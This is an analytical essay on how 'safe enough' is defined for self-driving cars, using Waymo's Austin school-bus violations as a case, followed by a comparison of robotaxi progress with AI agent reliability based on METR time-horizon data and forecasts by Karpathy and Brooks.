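Koopman and Wagner note that no standard for "safe enough" is universally accepted. They say developers could compare a car only with unimpaired drivers or aim for no at-fault harm at all. Waymo uses the first approach in testing. Its "NIEON" model (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) represents a sober driver who is already watching the danger develop. The model estimates when and how that driver would react, and a simulator shows whether the vehicles would still collide.

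In 2022 Waymo published a test that used a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from the Phoenix area. In simulation, it replaced the driver who hadn't started the crash with either its own software or NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the road. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The software did better than a model that is harder to beat than the average driver, but Waymo built both.

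NIEON is also mostly a standard for how a driver reacts. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts it with Koopman's careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the surroundings before anything goes wrong. In Santa Monica, Koopman's driver might have approached the school more slowly.

Nobody has measured how much safer careful drivers are, but figures for 2024 road deaths give a rough upper limit. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of those deaths, and crashes with speeding accounted for 29%. If no crash involved both, removing them all would cut the death rate by 59%. Many crashes do involve both, and a careful driver can still be hit by a drunk driver, so driving carefully probably reduces the risk of death by less than that.

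Suppose careful drivers have 59% fewer injury crashes than average. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer than average, would still have less than half as many as the careful drivers. Careful professionals might do better than other careful drivers, but Waymo says there is no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers to compare its cars with. The choice of human drivers for comparison therefore matters less for judging Waymo's overall crash rate than for judging what its cars do in a particular place.

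### How authorities word the standard

| Authority | Standard |
|---|---|
| Germany's ethics commission, 2017 | A "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" |
| UN rules, 2026 | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human driver's |
| US recall law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |

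The German wording is closest to a comparison of crash rates, and Koopman and Widen say that Waymo and Cruise both relied mainly on this idea to promote their safety. But the commission asked for more than a low crash rate. For example, it said that a car facing an unavoidable crash must not choose its victims by personal characteristics.

The British phrase sets a higher bar but can be read in two ways. It could mean that a fleet only has to be as safe overall as careful and competent drivers, or that it has to drive as they would in each situation, which is Koopman's test.

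The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept cars approved in one another's territory. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for this mutual acceptance. A UN official told AFP, the newspaper's source, that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

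An earlier draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems required them to drive at the level of a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules set no single number for that standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on how a company manages safety and on monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

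Under American recall law, NHTSA looks for a specific defect or a pattern of dangerous behaviour, not whether a vehicle is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen say that it has not traditionally weighed such problems against the vehicle's overall benefit. The law doesn't specify what makes a risk "unreasonable". ISO 26262, an engineering standard for road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", so the answer depends on the public's moral views.

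### What a safety case adds

The UN rules also require a safety case, like the one Waymo relied on to release its cars. A safety case is an argument for a broad claim, which for Waymo is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks that claim down by type of hazard, sets a standard for each and collects evidence that the cars meet it. It evaluates every new version of the software before release, and treats the crash record as a check on whether the process worked.

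Suppose the standard is at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars would need about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass. If 200 cars each met a stopped bus every second school day, collecting these encounters would take 300 school days. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and staged tests, and the strength of the argument depends on their quality.

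Critics can challenge a safety case one claim at a time, provided the company lets them read it. Its weakness is that the company largely assesses its own work. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the developer's safety case defines what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen want the safety case to show that the car meets a comprehensive set of constraints, including legal and ethical ones that other people have set.

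Koopman argues that the school-bus failures are a "collapse of Waymo's safety argument". That seems too strong, because the low crash rate is separate evidence that much of the argument is sound. But Waymo approved two unsuccessful fixes through the same process it uses to approve everything else in the car, so his doubts about that process are reasonable.

### One school bus

A self-driving fleet could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a car that passes a school bus stopped with its lights flashing. If nobody is hurt, the injury crash rate doesn't count the violation.

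Waymo's Austin fleet easily counts as a good driver if judged by its crash rate. Koopman reports that the city's school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars for illegally passing school buses. The local fleet has about 200 cars, which at Waymo's usual mileage would drive about 4.8 million miles in an 18-week semester. Waymo's published rates for Austin imply about 13 fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have. Suppose that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. That rate is probably too high, because it would mean about seven injured children from the more than 7,000 violations the district has issued in all. Even at that rate, the 24 passes by Waymo's cars would cause an average of 0.024 injuries.

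Waymo declined the district's request to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading. If the pause had removed 15% of the fleet's miles and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about two more injury crashes a semester. Hitting a child is likely to be worse than a typical injury crash, but these numbers make Waymo's refusal easier to defend than it sounds.

By the same arithmetic, if the 200 cars met 100 stopped buses a day and drove past every one, they would injure about eight children a semester. That is still fewer than the 13 injury crashes they avoided elsewhere, so the fleet would have a positive balance of risks, but no city would tolerate it.

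The NIEON model is little help here because no child stepped out, so there was no conflict to react to. But a careful and competent driver would have stayed behind the bus, so the car fails Koopman's test. It also fails the British standard if that applies to each situation, though the fleet could meet the standard if it applies to its driving as a whole. Under the UN rules, passing the bus once wouldn't automatically disqualify the fleet, but a company also has to demonstrate compliance with traffic law, and a series of violations would be hard to explain.

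Waymo's cars may not match the average driver around school buses. Koopman estimates that roughly 1% of Austin's human drivers commit school bus violations, compared with 12 violations per 100 Waymos. A Waymo drives about five times as far as an ordinary car, so its violation rate per mile is two to three times the human rate. This estimate is crude because nobody knows how many stopped buses either group met. Koopman also cites the district's figure that about 98% of drivers who received a violation didn't receive a second, whereas violations by Waymo's cars continued after a fix.

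American recall law shows most clearly that a lower crash rate is not enough. Waymo had to correct a pattern of illegally passing school buses although it knew of no resulting collisions, and its taxis kept running while it did so. Koopman suggests a stricter temporary measure: treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The cars would sometimes wait behind a parked bus, making their passengers late. But the fleet would keep almost all of its safety advantage, so the 13 avoided crashes are not a reason to reject the measure.

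## Should other AI systems be expected to take as long?

Self-driving cars took well over a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to a limited product, and some researchers expect similarly slow progress with AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing software, testing it and correcting errors.

### Karpathy's decade and Brooks's long tail

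Some people in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. In October of that year, Andrej Karpathy replied that this would be the decade of agents. He told Patel that he used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but they couldn't yet do an intern's job, partly because they didn't retain what people taught them. His ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

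Many of his intuitions came from his time at Tesla. He thinks the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where mistakes do serious harm. He thinks this applies to serious software too, because one error can leak the personal data of millions of people. If he is right, agents would need to add nines of reliability one at a time, as cars did.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that unless developers carefully restrict where an AI system works, it will face a long tail of special cases that "take decades to discover and fix". A chess program never meets an unexpected piece, but a self-driving car may meet tumbleweed, a tornado or a sheet of styrofoam. Brooks adds that people who watch a system do one task well usually overestimate what else it can do.

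### How Brooks's forecasts have done

Brooks deserves careful attention because he puts dates on his predictions and scores them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions from 2018 had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

One of Brooks's 2018 predictions was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15 metropolitan areas, but it would still have to more than triple that number, so Brooks is still very likely to be right.

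In 2018 he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo offered something that looked like this in San Francisco eight years early. But he doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars, and he puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing".

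The distinction matters for costs, but it also makes it hard for Brooks's forecasts to turn out too pessimistic. Most passengers would call a taxi driverless if nobody was in the driver's seat. In January he wrote that such cars were believed to need help every few miles, but Waymo's cars in California got help about once every 200 miles last summer. He also wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment, but it was carrying the public before the end of the year.

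### Hours at 50%, minutes at 99%

The argument from driving to agents needs three claims:

- A good demonstration shows that a system often succeeds, not that it almost always does.
- Useful work requires a system that almost always succeeds.
- Agents will take about as long as cars did to become that reliable.

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, show the difference between succeeding often and succeeding almost always. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds four times in five. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR measured in the spring of 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI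 are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours.

We can use these two figures to estimate how short the tasks must be for higher reliability. METR's method amounts to assuming that

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly longer tasks become harder. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. With h at 16 hours and t at four, k must be 1, so the odds are simply 16/t. For 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, the task can take a person only about ten minutes. For 99.9%, it can take about one minute. If the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours or the 80% horizon is shorter than four, the drop is even steeper.

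The ten-minute figure may still be too generous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from two minutes to 30. Shortening an agent's tasks within that range might therefore make it only slightly more reliable.

Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam estimates from company data that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from METR timing its tasks with generally skilled programmers, but an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster, which is too small a difference to explain the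 whole gap.

### When mistakes are cheap

Unlike a self-driving taxi, though, an agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent has failed. She spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours per task, or about 2.1 hours instead of three.

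If checking the agent's work takes more than about 1.4 hours, she would do better without it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes needing substantial correction, so checking isn't always quick.

Retries help too, especially when a program can check the answer. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. The true figure will be lower because an agent that misunderstands a task once may well do so again. But a car can't retry a turn when it's already in the middle of the intersection.

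Karpathy's comparison is much stronger for work that nobody can review in time or undo. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a serious mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent would get through seven years of work much sooner. A company that ran 1,000 agents around the clock, each at human speed, would do seven years of work, about 14,000 hours, in 14 hours. Even if the agents were as reliable as that driver, they would make a serious mistake more than once a day.

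### How fast the nines arrive

The claim that agents will improve as slowly as cars did is the weakest part of the argument. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on its method, gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. About a year later, Mythos Preview's horizon was more than eight times as long. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). On several other tests that researchers designed to be hard for AI, models went from failing nearly every task to passing nearly every task within about a year in 2025 and 2026.

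In its paper, METR attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. This counts against the view that agents are becoming more capable without becoming more reliable.

In METR's paper, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible doubling time in 2024 at four months, and the jump from o3 to Mythos Preview fits that faster pace. Horizons grow tenfold in about 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. Under the formula above, with k at 1, a tenfold longer horizon cuts the odds of failing at any given task to a tenth, adding roughly one nine of reliability. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, and Google's early test records work out to about three years. So agents are clearly ahead of Tesla's pace only if the faster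 doubling continues.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

OpenAI's figures from real work also fit the faster pace. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. At those rates, the odds of success would rise tenfold every 13 to 15 months. If that continued, agents would succeed on 99% of the two-to-four-hour tasks by about mid-2029 and on 99.9% by late 2030, well before the end of Karpathy's decade.

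Such an extrapolation could be badly wrong if engineers fix the common failures first, as in the earlier example of common and rare hazards. Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

### What driving didn't have

Agents have some advantages that self-driving cars lacked for most of their history. Patel argued that engineers spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which general models now provide from the start. Moving an agent to a new kind of work might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this general models really provide, since language models still make many mistakes. He also thought that software engineering is far broader than driving.

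Karpathy readily accepted Patel's point about cost. A company can start another copy of a model without buying a car or building a depot, and he called work with bits "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Software also usually needs fewer permits. An agent can often spend several minutes on a decision, whereas a car has to respond in a fraction of a second.

Agents may also speed up the research that improves them. In November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. But the public can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found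 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

### When nobody can define success

Progress has been fastest where a program can check the result, as with a proof or code that has to pass tests. Developers can then use reinforcement learning without first settling what good work is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024 but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

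*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A useful test is a bit like a good left turn, in that experts can often recognise one without being able to write down what makes it good.

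In OpenAI's breakdown, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. Code is supposed to be the easy case because the result can be tested, but the 25% success rate shows that being able to run tests isn't enough to make a task easy.

### Which work resembles driving?

Work resembles driving if errors are expensive, nobody can undo them, and unexpected things can happen.

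| Work | Cost of an error | Can people undo it? | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that a program checks | Another attempt | Yes | Closed |
| Writing code that a colleague reviews | The colleague's time | Usually, before release | Mostly closed |
| Changing a live payment system | Many people's money or data | Often not | Open |
| Choosing a research direction | Months of work | Partly | Open, with no agreed measure of success |
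| Helping a frail person out of bed | Injury | No | Open |

The last kind of work is probably harder than driving. Brooks knows of no robot that can reliably do even one such task for elderly people. Theorem proving hardly resembles driving, so the history of robotaxis gives little reason to expect slow progress in it.

Most coding agents today are more like driver assistance than driverless cars, because a person checks the work and remains responsible for it. They are already popular in that role. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. But Tesla sold driver assistance for years before it removed the driver, so heavy use of supervised agents doesn't show that unsupervised ones are close.

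Pessimists also have to account for driverless taxis, which arrived once companies restricted where the cars went. Brooks's rule allows for this, since it applies only to systems that developers haven't carefully restricted. He praises coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field. If agents follow the same path as cars, we should expect them to work unsupervised in some restricted jobs long before anyone can trust them with every job.

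### How much can one case show?

Even if agents closely resembled cars, driving would be only one case. Google took 11 years to go from a serious start to a limited public product, but driving may have been unusually slow or quick, and agents may be too. Suppose the times for different technologies follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them between a third of the typical time and three times the typical time. If Google's time is all we know, there is an 80% chance that the next technology will take between 18 months and 80 years.

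Driving also comes up so often because it was famously late, so it isn't a random example. Brooks's scorecard also includes SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which progressed faster than he expected. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Progress can also be slow in a closed world. Claude Shannon outlined how to program a computer to play chess in 1950, and no machine beat the world champion until the 1990s.

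Even the figure of 11 years depends on where we start and stop counting. The Phoenix service came 25 years after the long trips of 1995. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving still isn't finished, because he takes the term to mean a world in which people don't need a driving licence.

The missed forecasts are better evidence about forecasters than about how quickly machines improve. Karpathy blamed much of the optimism about AI on fundraising and the wish for attention, and companies had similar reasons to promise early driverless cars. That justifies some scepticism about the dates companies give, but it isn't a basis for deciding how many years to add. Sergey Brin's forecast was for 2017, and someone who added ten years to it would have expected driverless rides in 2027, but the public could take one in Phoenix in 2020.
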